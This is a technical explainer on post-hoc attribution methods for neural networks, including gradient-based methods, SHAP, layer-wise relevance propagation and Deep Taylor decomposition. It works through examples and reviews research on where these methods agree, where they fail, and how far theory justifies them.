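# Post-hoc attribution beyond heatmaps: when it works, when it fails, and whether theory helps

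## What is post-hoc attribution, and what is it used for besides heatmaps?

Post-hoc attribution techniques analyse a machine-learning model after training. Each technique takes one output of the model and scores every part of the input, or every internal part of the model, by how much that part contributed to the output. The techniques belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learning decisions understandable to people. Most of the widely used methods appeared between 2014 and 2017, and their results are usually shown as a heatmap, in which colour marks the pixels with high scores.

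*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes the post-hoc approach as first training whatever model performs best, then looking for the strategy behind its decisions. The alternative is a self-explainable model, such as a linear one, whose structure directly shows how much each input contributes.

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution as a list of scores, one for each input feature, for one of the network's outputs, chosen by the user. For an input x with features x₁ to x_N and a chosen output f(x), the scores are R₁ to R_N. If the input is an image, the user can lay the scores out in its shape to make a heatmap, typically coloured red where a feature raises the output and blue where it lowers it. The definition doesn't require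 a picture, and the same idea extends to components inside the network (weights, neurons, filters, attention heads or layers).

The attribution depends on the choice of scoring target. Samek and colleagues give the example of a photograph with both a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles receive positive relevance if the target is the network's raw score for "passenger car". If the target is instead the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive's relevance becomes negative, because evidence for a locomotive lowers the probability of a car.

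### The main families of method

The simplest method is gradient×input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature i, and the multiplication accounts for how much of the feature is present. The computation needs only one backward pass through the network, but it relies on the slope at a single point, which is erratic in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to an image classifier and found that the gradient for "barbell" changed far more quickly than the prediction.

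Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average. The user chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance, or the average of the dataset), and the method averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference that the features make between them.

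Ablation measures an effect directly. It removes a feature, or replaces it with its baseline value, and records the change in the output:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

The procedure is called occlusion when the features are image patches. It works on any model a user can query, even one behind a web service, but it requires running the model again for each feature.

SHAP extends ablation from single features to combinations of them. It estimates Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The score of feature i is

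Rᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, the features arrive one at a time in a random order, and Rᵢ is the average change in the output at the moment when feature i arrives. The exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, which is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features, so practical versions sample a small share of the sets.

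Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the internal structure of the network. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. In the basic version, each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent forward:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If the network has no bias terms, the total relevance is the same in every layer, which the LRP literature calls conservation. Other propagation rules divide the relevance differently, and Deep Taylor decomposition is a framework for deriving them. Samek and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, compared the speed of attribution methods on the image classifier VGG-16. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, against 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients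 and 2.4 for occlusion. This speed matters much more for scoring every image in a large dataset than for making a single heatmap.

### Where the methods agree and where they part

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the linear case with two investments. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, which yields 115,000. With a baseline of zero, gradient×input assigns 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 to the first investment and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 to the second. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers because the slope is constant. Ablating the first investment lowers the capital by 105,000, to 10,000. The first investment's Shapley value is also 105,000, because it adds that amount whether or not the second is already included. LRP splits the 115,000 in the ratio 105,000 to 10,000, which gives the same result.

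The derivatives alone, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order. They are useful for deciding where to invest the next dollar, but not for explaining where the 115,000 came from.

Samek and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for every linear model without a constant term, provided that the baseline is zero. It can fail when the model multiplies two features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each feature ½. Ablation gives each feature 1, because removing either one brings the output to zero. Gradient×input also gives each feature 1, so under both of these methods the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first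 feature and 1 to the second. The basic LRP rule, which divides up weighted sums, does not cover a product without a further convention.

None of these answers contains a mistake. The two features matter only in combination, and a single number per feature cannot express that. Ancona and colleagues formalize this limit by asking whether the scores of a group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They prove that gradient×input, integrated gradients, the ε-rule variant of LRP and single-feature ablation all pass this test for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

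Correlated features add another source of disagreement. To compute v(S), SHAP has to fill in the absent features. It can draw them independently of the features that are present or draw values that are plausible given those features, and the two choices lead to different Shapley values unless the features are independent. Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Binder, who works on LRP, makes a similar point in the talk *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps* (2022), which says that there are as many definitions of explanation as there are questions.

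### Three things that "it works" can mean

A claim that an attribution method works can mean that the method is faithful, i.e. that its scores closely match what the model computes. It can also mean that the scores help a person understand or use the model, or that they improve decisions made from them automatically, without anyone looking at them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

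Integrated gradients shows that an explanation can be faithful to the network and still be hard for a person to use. In a common test of faithfulness, Samek and colleagues deleted pixels from images in order of their scores and measured how the class score fell. The initial fall was steepest with the ranking from integrated gradients. Yet in their example of a dog, the picture looked almost intact with 10% of its pixels deleted, although most of the class score had gone. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but these did not make up a visible dog. Samek and colleagues also used the file size of the heatmap to measure readability, reasoning that people cope better with less information. On VGG-16 the average was 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for integrated gradients. File size is a crude proxy, since a blank image would score best. The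 proper measure would be how much better people perform a task with the explanation than without it, but Samek and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are hard to set up.

Success in an automatic decision is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of a network's filters and accuracy does not change. The ranking was good enough for that deletion, but if the network had far more filters than it needed, deleting a random 10% might have worked too. We therefore learn most about the ranking by comparing it with simpler criteria.

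### Uses beyond visualisation

The XAI group at Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where much of the work on LRP has taken place, has a research programme to use explanations "beyond mere visualization". Its page describes software that searches whole datasets for a model's failure modes "in seconds", techniques that make a model unlearn a particular prediction strategy, and the use of LRP to find and remove unneeded parts of a network. It also describes LRP-guided training for new domains with few examples, and studies of muscle activation and the causes of disease. The page states the aims of the tools' developers, and Sebastian Lapuschkin of the institute co-wrote all nine publications listed there, so it gives no independent confirmation.

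Samek (2024), in the summer-school lecture *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, describes using relevance scores against catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The scores identify the neurons that the old task needs, and the engineer freezes those neurons before training continues. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, mentions detecting wrongly labelled examples through disagreement between explanations. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss scientific discovery and choosing interventions, such as a medication that might lower a patient's predicted risk of death.

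| Use | What receives a score | Decision that follows | Cost of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Input features, across a whole dataset | Which groups of predictions a person inspects | A fault stays hidden, or a false alarm wastes time |
| Finding wrong labels | Input features of each example | Which labels to correct or discard | Sound examples leave the training data |
| Correcting a model | Input features, or directions in a hidden layer | What to suppress or penalise | The model loses a useful feature or keeps a spurious one |
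| Pruning | Weights, neurons or filters | What to delete | Accuracy falls |
| Preventing forgetting | Neurons | What to freeze before new training | The old skill disappears, or the new one has no room |
| Locating a mechanism in a language model | Attention heads, neurons or layers | Which components to study or edit | Researchers explain or edit the wrong component |
| Scientific inference | Input variables | Which hypothesis to test or treatment to try | A futile experiment or a useless treatment |

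People still seldom use the tools for anything except visualisation, as Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Beyond explaining*, a review of methods for improving models with explanations.

Heatmaps tolerate attribution errors better than most of the decisions in the table do. For example, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly on Inception V3, a large image classifier. The resulting heatmap was speckled, but a viewer may still make out the region that matters. Sign errors can do more harm when an engineer uses the scores to choose which filter to delete. If three filters have scores of +5, −4 and +0.1, a rule that deletes the lowest signed score removes the second filter, and a rule that deletes the score closest to zero removes the third. If the minus sign was an error, the first rule deletes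 an important filter.

Errors of scale are also hard to see in a heatmap. Software usually adjusts the colours to each map's own range, so a map looks the same if every score in it is ten times too large. Pruning compares scores from different layers, so if one layer's scores come out ten times too large relative to the rest, that layer keeps nearly all its filters and the others lose too many. Samek's lecture lists more comparable scores across layers as an advantage of LRP, because conservation gives every layer the same total. Viewers also don't notice when two neighbouring pixels swap ranks, but when a cut-off is applied, the order determines what is kept and what is removed.

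A heatmap can be imprecise and still be readable, but viewers fill the gaps with their expectations. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour the method whose pictures match those expectations, even when another method reflects the network's behaviour more closely. When attributions drive an automatic decision, someone can at least check the result, such as the accuracy after pruning.

### How far to trust the scores

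Samek, Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and their colleagues argue that attribution is reliable when users choose and apply the method carefully. Their review concludes that users can now interpret virtually any complex model without giving up accuracy. As practical evidence, they cite heatmaps revealing that a leading model in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Nobody had noticed this for almost a decade. They also show that a commonly used LRP rule follows from Deep Taylor decomposition, which gives the rule a theoretical justification in addition to its clean heatmaps.

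Their worked example of an age classifier shows what "care" involves. The first heatmaps, from gradients and from one LRP rule in all layers, were too noisy to read, so the researchers switched to a combination of rules that gave clearer ones. These suggested that the model treated a broad smile as evidence against the age group over 60. The researchers then trained the network further on about 260,000 celebrity photographs, and accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.0%. In the new heatmaps, smiles no longer counted against old age, but there was a new dependence on glasses. The example supports the claim that attribution can draw attention to a fault. It is weaker evidence that attribution improved the model, because so many extra faces would probably have raised accuracy anyway. Trying settings until the heatmap makes sense also introduces the bias that Ancona and colleagues describe.

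The developers also acknowledge limits. Samek and colleagues write that foundational theory has so far been limited, that there is no agreement on what makes an explanation optimal, and that a correct and an incorrect strategy can produce the same explanation. Weber and colleagues conclude that explanations can significantly improve a model, but that success varies with the model, dataset and explanation method.

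Haufe and colleagues raise a more basic objection that applies even to linear models, where the methods all agree. Let the target be Y, let X₂ be noise unrelated to Y, and let the other measured feature be X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the noise and leaves Y. If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2, and with a zero baseline the methods assign −2 to the first feature and +3 to the second. The second feature gets the larger score even though it carries no information about Y. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable, and they list gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition among the methods that give it a score. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough for diagnosing models, discovery or choosing interventions, and that the field should define what a correct explanation is for each purpose before designing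 methods.

Whether the +3 is an error depends on the use. The high score is right for pruning, because removing the connection from X₂ would ruin the predictions, but a scientist would be wrong to take X₂ for a cause or a sign of Y. The objection therefore applies most to the use in the last row of the table and hardly at all to pruning, which Haufe and colleagues do not discuss. The developers of LRP have accepted part of the objection. Samek's lecture cites earlier work by Haufe on the same problem and presents a way of locating unwanted features that is less sensitive to such noise.

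Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a model with perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not tell a scientist how the phenomenon works, because the model may reach the right outcomes through a different process. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but argues that standard practice cannot guarantee it, since models aren't trained to support them. The researchers have a stake in that conclusion because they are proposing a rival approach, much as the developers of LRP have a stake in theirs.

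Researchers disagree most sharply about how much a theoretical derivation should count in a method's favor. Samek and colleagues treat a link to Deep Taylor decomposition or to Shapley values as a reason to prefer one method over another. Haufe and colleagues reply that the existing axioms are useful sanity checks but don't specify what a correct score would be, so a method can satisfy them and still mislead the person who relies on it.

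## How does Deep Taylor decomposition produce its scores?

Deep Taylor decomposition began as an attempt to give LRP a mathematical basis. The first LRP rules conserved relevance, but so would many others, and the choice among them was mostly heuristic. Montavon, Bach and three colleagues, all of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, derived propagation rules from the Taylor expansion in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). The Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and slopes at that point.

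### Expanding the whole network at once

Let f(x) be a network output that is zero when an object is absent from an image and positive when it is present. The expansion needs a root point x̃, an input for which f(x̃) = 0. Then

f(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) + remainder

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one feature. The remainder contains the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues leave it out of the scores because most of these terms involve several features at once and are hard to divide among them.

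The root point has the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. In an example from Montavon and colleagues, the input is a photograph of a building, and the ideal root is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they can receive relevance.

Such a point is hard to find. Searching for the root nearest to x, the obvious candidate, requires running the network many times, and the search may fail because the problem is not convex. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists two further problems that the method's developers have raised. First, the nearest root may be an adversarial point, an input that differs from x by a tiny perturbation but produces a very different output. The difference x − x̃ is then uninterpretable noise. Second, the gradient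 of a deep network is noisy even where its output is accurate, so the slope at any single root is unreliable.

Montavon and colleagues tried the direct expansion on a small network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and zero otherwise. They counted a point as a root if the output there was below 10% of its original value, and used the nearest such point. A large fraction of the relevance at the output still did not reach the pixels.

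### Expanding one neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each neuron separately. A ReLU neuron, the most common type in image classifiers, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

R = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b)

Here R is both the neuron's output and the relevance to divide among its inputs. The derivation requires a bias b of zero or less, so that the neuron outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. If R = 0, there is nothing to divide. If R is positive, the roots are all the points where the weighted sum plus the bias equals zero. They form a line for two inputs and a plane for three. To pick one, the user chooses a search direction v and moves from x along it until the sum reaches zero:

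x̃ = x − t·v, with t = R / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ

The slope with respect to input i is wᵢ on the active side of the neuron, and the method uses that slope at the root as well. The relevance of input i is therefore wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), which gives the general rule:

Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ) · R

In a layer with many neurons, an input's score is the sum of the shares it receives from all of them. Only v is free to choose, and each familiar rule corresponds to one choice of v. In the table, wᵢ⁺ = max(wᵢ, 0) and wᵢ⁻ = min(wᵢ, 0).

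| Rule | Search direction vᵢ | Each input's share is proportional to | Range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | xᵢ | xᵢwᵢ | Any range that includes zero |
| w² | wᵢ | wᵢ² | All real numbers |
| z⁺ | xᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | xᵢwᵢ⁺ | Zero or more |
| Gamma | (1 + γ)xᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise xᵢ | xᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) | Zero or more |
| zᴮ | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢ > 0, xᵢ − hᵢ if wᵢ < 0 | xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻ | Between limits lᵢ and hᵢ |

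LRP-0 is the basic rule from the previous section. The gamma rule, a later addition, equals LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches z⁺ as γ grows. The zᴮ rule suits pixels, whose values are bounded. It searches in the direction of the image that minimises the neuron's weighted input, with every positively weighted pixel at its minimum and every negatively weighted pixel at its maximum.

A small example shows why the range matters. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1), no bias and inputs (0, 3), and both inputs come from other ReLU neurons, so they cannot be negative. The w² rule splits the output of 3 equally between the inputs, so half of the relevance goes to a feature that is absent. Its root point is (−1.5, 1.5), which the layer below could never produce. The z⁺ rule gives all 3 to the second input, with a root point at (0, 0). *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise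 Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes a similar criticism of sensitivity analysis, which also scores the features of a linear model by their squared weights. The paper argues that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it.

### A worked example

A neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −0.5) and no bias outputs 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. For LRP-0 the search direction is the input itself, so Σvᵢwᵢ = 1.5 and t = 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. The root point is (2, 1) − 1 × (2, 1) = (0, 0). The first input scores 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 and the second scores −0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.5. The same steps give the rest of the table.

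| Rule | v | Σvᵢwᵢ | t | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | (0, 0) | (2, −0.5) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) | (1.8, −0.3) |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| w² | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 1.2 | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, 0.3) |

Every pair of scores adds up to 1.5. Setting the second input to zero raises the output from 1.5 to 2, so this input was lowering the output by 0.5. Of the three original rules (LRP-0, z⁺ and w²), however, only LRP-0 gives it a negative score. The gamma rule, a compromise, gives it a negative score closer to zero.

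The scores disagree because each rule compares the input with a different root point, and each score is correct for its own comparison. At the LRP-0 root both inputs are absent, which gives the same comparison as deletion. At the z⁺ root the second input is still at its actual value of 1, so it scores zero. At the w² root the second input is 1.6. Lowering it to its actual value of 1 raises the output by 0.3, so it scores +0.3.

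Under the zᴮ rule, the scores also depend on the minimum and maximum allowed for each input. If both inputs can vary between 0 and 2, the scores are again (1.2, 0.3). If the maximum is 5, they become (0.75, 0.75), although the neuron and the input values are the same.

All four rules in the table rank the second input last, so a program that automatically deletes the lowest-ranked input deletes the same input with any of them. The results differ when a program uses the sign or size of a score. With z⁺, a program that deletes every input with a score of zero would delete the second input and change the output by a third. A program that searches for evidence against a class would find the second input with LRP-0 or gamma but miss it with z⁺ or w².

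An engineer should therefore choose a root point that matches the planned intervention. If the intervention sets components to zero, the natural choice is the root at zero. The scores can still differ from the intervention's effect. LRP-0 gives the first input a score of 2, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1.5 because a ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero.

### What conservation and positivity guarantee

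Under the general rule, the shares add up to one for any direction v (unless the denominator is zero), so each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received. Because this conservation holds for every direction, it gives no basis for choosing between the rules.

A heatmap is positive if none of its scores is negative, which holds whenever vᵢwᵢ is never negative, as with the w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules. Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it is both conservative and positive, and they prove that these three rules are consistent for a one-layer network when the inputs lie in the stated range. In the experiment with pairs of digits, the w² and zᴮ rules preserved the total. Both produced blurred heatmaps, but the w² heatmaps were slightly out of line with the digits, while the zᴮ heatmaps were complete and well aligned. Neither result tests faithfulness, because the preserved totals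 confirm the algebra and the alignment was judged by eye.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues point out that a heatmap is consistent even if it spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels or assigns all of it to the first one. They also state that positivity assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The second input in the worked example is contradictory evidence, so any rule that guarantees positive scores must misrepresent its effect.

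LRP-0 allows negative scores but has a numerical weakness. Suppose the contributions to a neuron are 10 and −9.9 and the relevance to divide is 1. The denominator is 0.1, and the scores come out as 100 and −99. The epsilon rule stabilises the division by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as the sum:

Rᵢ = xᵢwᵢ / (Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ + ε) · R

Some relevance is lost in return. With an exaggerated ε of 0.5, the scores in the worked example shrink from (2, −0.5) to (1.5, −0.375), so their sum falls from 1.5 to 1.125. The smaller scores correspond to a Taylor expansion around (0.5, 0.25), a point just short of the root. The neuron's output at that point is 0.375, which equals the lost relevance.

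The framework does not cover every LRP rule. The αβ-rule, from the original LRP paper, handles positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and β, with α − β = 1. For non-negative inputs, α = 1 and β = 0 give the z⁺ rule. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that α = 1 and β = 0 is the only setting of the αβ-rule with a Deep Taylor derivation, while the epsilon and gamma rules both have one. In the worked example, α = 2 and β = 1 give scores of (3, −1.5). The second score has the right sign but is three times as large as the effect of deleting that input. The only root that produces these scores is (−1, −2), but ReLU activations cannot be negative.

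### From one neuron to a deep network

So far, a neuron's relevance has been equal to its output. This is no longer true lower in a deep network, where a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues therefore use a "relevance model", a function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. They offer one version that requires training and one that does not.

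The training-free version assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation multiplied by a positive constant, Rₖ = cₖaₖ. Written in terms of the layer below, this is

Rₖ = cₖ · max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

which is another ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by cₖ. In the general rule, cₖ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The one-layer rules therefore carry over to every layer, and the user never has to compute a root point or the constant itself.

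The assumption is somewhat plausible. Under the z⁺ rule, each neuron's relevance equals its activation times a sum over the neurons above it. That sum also depends on the other activations, so it is only approximately constant. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this approximation can hold only if the root points stay close to the input.

### Different rules in different layers

Early applications of LRP used a single rule throughout the network. In ReLU networks, using LRP-0 in every layer is identical to gradient×input, so its scores are just as erratic in deep models. Using the z⁺ rule in every layer gives smooth heatmaps, but they hardly change with the class. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied z⁺ throughout VGG-16 to a photograph of a cat and a Bernese mountain dog, and the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and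 "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas. They attribute this to the rule assigning relevance to whatever features activate neurons strongly, regardless of which output it started from.

Practitioners had already begun to combine rules, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual pattern:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-0 or the epsilon rule keeps the evidence for and against each class apart.
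- In the convolutional layers below, the αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 avoids the noisy gradients.
- In the input layer, and sometimes a few layers above it, the flat rule divides relevance equally among all inputs, or the zᴮ rule takes its place.

The flat rule makes heatmaps coarser and easier to read, but it ignores the weights, so an input with a weight of zero gets the same share of relevance as the others. Sarpong and Commey warn that some LRP rules can assign relevance to a feature with no influence on the model, and the flat rule is a clear example.

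Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, then tested the combination against single rules. They measured the proportion of positive relevance that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. A second measure multiplies this proportion by the ratio of image area to box area, which gives more credit for locating small objects. They used about 10,000 PASCAL VOC images with the network CaffeNet, and 50,000 ImageNet images with the deeper VGG-16.

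| Rules | VOC: share in box | VOC: weighted | ImageNet: share in box | ImageNet: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, α = 2, flat input layer | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Combination, α = 1, flat input layer | 0.535 | 2.598 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

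The advantage is large on PASCAL VOC, where an image often contains several classes. For objects that filled at most a quarter of the image, the combination with α = 2 put 30.7% of the positive relevance in the box, compared with 16.3% when every layer used α = 1 and β = 0. The advantage is less clear on ImageNet, where replacing the single rule with the α = 1 combination raised the weighted score by only 0.095 and slightly lowered the unweighted share. Changing α from 1 to 2 within the combination raised the weighted score by 0.198, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that combining rules matters more than tuning their parameters.

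The measure also assumes that the networks base their decisions on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colours, and covering the object reduced the class score more sharply. This supports the assumption on average, but a faithful heatmap would still score badly for an image where the network relies on the background. The measure also counts only positive relevance, so it cannot detect errors like the one in the worked example, where a rule hides the negative effect of an input.

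The combination has since spread to other fields, including geoscience, where *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes it as a way to combine the strengths of two rules and limit their weaknesses. The details remain unsettled. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends the gamma rule for the lower layers, while Sarpong and Commey's survey assigns it to the upper ones. The 2025 paper also lists as a drawback that users have to adjust the parameters or the mixture of rules for each dataset. For object detectors, *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) found no established practice and used the combination developed for classifiers. Some users still prefer α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, which *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies on the grounds that the rule has no parameter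 to set and produces only positive scores.

### How far theory can guide the choice

The best argument for the theory is that it makes the assumptions behind the formulas explicit. The z⁺ formula doesn't show when to use it, but its derivation assumes that inputs are zero or more, so a user whose layer has negative inputs knows that the rule needs changing. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024), for example, describes a generalised gamma rule that handles positive and negative inputs symmetrically. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the αβ-rule requires positive activations, which the output layer does not guarantee, and that violating this requirement can reverse the sign of every score in the layers below. A program that relies on the sign would then treat all the evidence for a class as evidence against it.

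Theory can also reduce the need for tuning. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but that α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. When Montavon and colleagues compared heatmaps on both networks and on handwritten digits, the Deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar in every setting, whereas the best parameters for the older LRP rules changed each time. However, the older rules produced sharper heatmaps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and Montavon and colleagues could not yet explain why. All of these comparisons were visual.

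The range of the inputs narrows the choice of rule but can leave more than one option. In the worked example, all four root points are non-negative, so the range of ReLU activations allows all four sets of scores. Yet the second input's score is negative under LRP-0 and gamma, zero under z⁺ and positive under w². The localisation results also fit poorly with the theory's original recommendation to use z⁺ in every layer except the first. The closest configuration in the table, α = 1 and β = 0 throughout, did worse on PASCAL VOC than any other LRP variant tested. The best weighted scores on both datasets came from α = 2, which has no Deep Taylor derivation.

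Sixt and Landgraf quote the developers' later recommendation to inspect the network's layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". Asking a person may be sensible for a heatmap, but a pruning program has no reader, so its designer needs another criterion, such as how well each rule's scores predict the effect of ablation.

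## Does Deep Taylor decomposition guarantee a correct explanation?

Users of LRP often cite its derivation from Deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust its scores. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf point out that a 2022 overview co-written by Samek praises LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". They dispute this reasoning on two grounds. Some rules that the theory recommends produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the class they are meant to explain, and the theory permits so many root points that deriving a rule from it proves very little.

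### How a heatmap loses the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) find that the insensitivity comes from rules that pass on only positive relevance, such as z⁺. Under these rules, each layer divides its relevance among the neurons below in non-negative shares that are fixed for a given input. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 40% to the second, while the second upper neuron sends 30% and 70%. These shares form a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7).

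If the top neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", and every layer has the same shares, passing relevance down through n layers means raising the matrix to the nth power. Each row of the result shows where one class's relevance ends up.

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" | Difference between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 | 0.09 |
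| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 | 0.002 |

After five layers, the relevance is split about 43 to 57 whichever class the user asked about. The class still determines the total, but scaling each heatmap to its own range hides that difference too. The rows converge because each extra layer replaces them with weighted averages, which lie closer together than the rows they combine. The resulting matrix is almost rank-one, meaning that its rows are nearly multiples of each other.

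Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entries in the same position, in which case relevance travels along separate routes.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Convergence was exponential in the researchers' simulations, but its speed depends on how thoroughly each layer mixes its inputs. Fully connected layers mix all their inputs. 1×1 convolutions never mix different positions in the image, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Larger, overlapping kernels mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers.

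The collapse happens because Montavon and colleagues' rules use only non-negative shares. This guarantees positive scores, which the researchers counted as an advantage.

The effect is visible in real networks. Sixt and colleagues used LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which is equivalent to z⁺, to explain VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" outputs for the same image. After they scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was only 0.000371.

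They also replaced the networks' parameters with random values, starting at the last layer, to see whether the explanations changed. They ran their tests on 200 images, using VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and five other methods with modified backpropagation rules gave explanations that did not depend on the later layers' parameters. Only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, gave explanations that did.

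The researchers also used DeepLIFT to test the proposed cause. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other as they pass backward through the layers. When they removed that influence, DeepLIFT collapsed too. This is stronger evidence than the failures alone because the test changed only the suspected cause.

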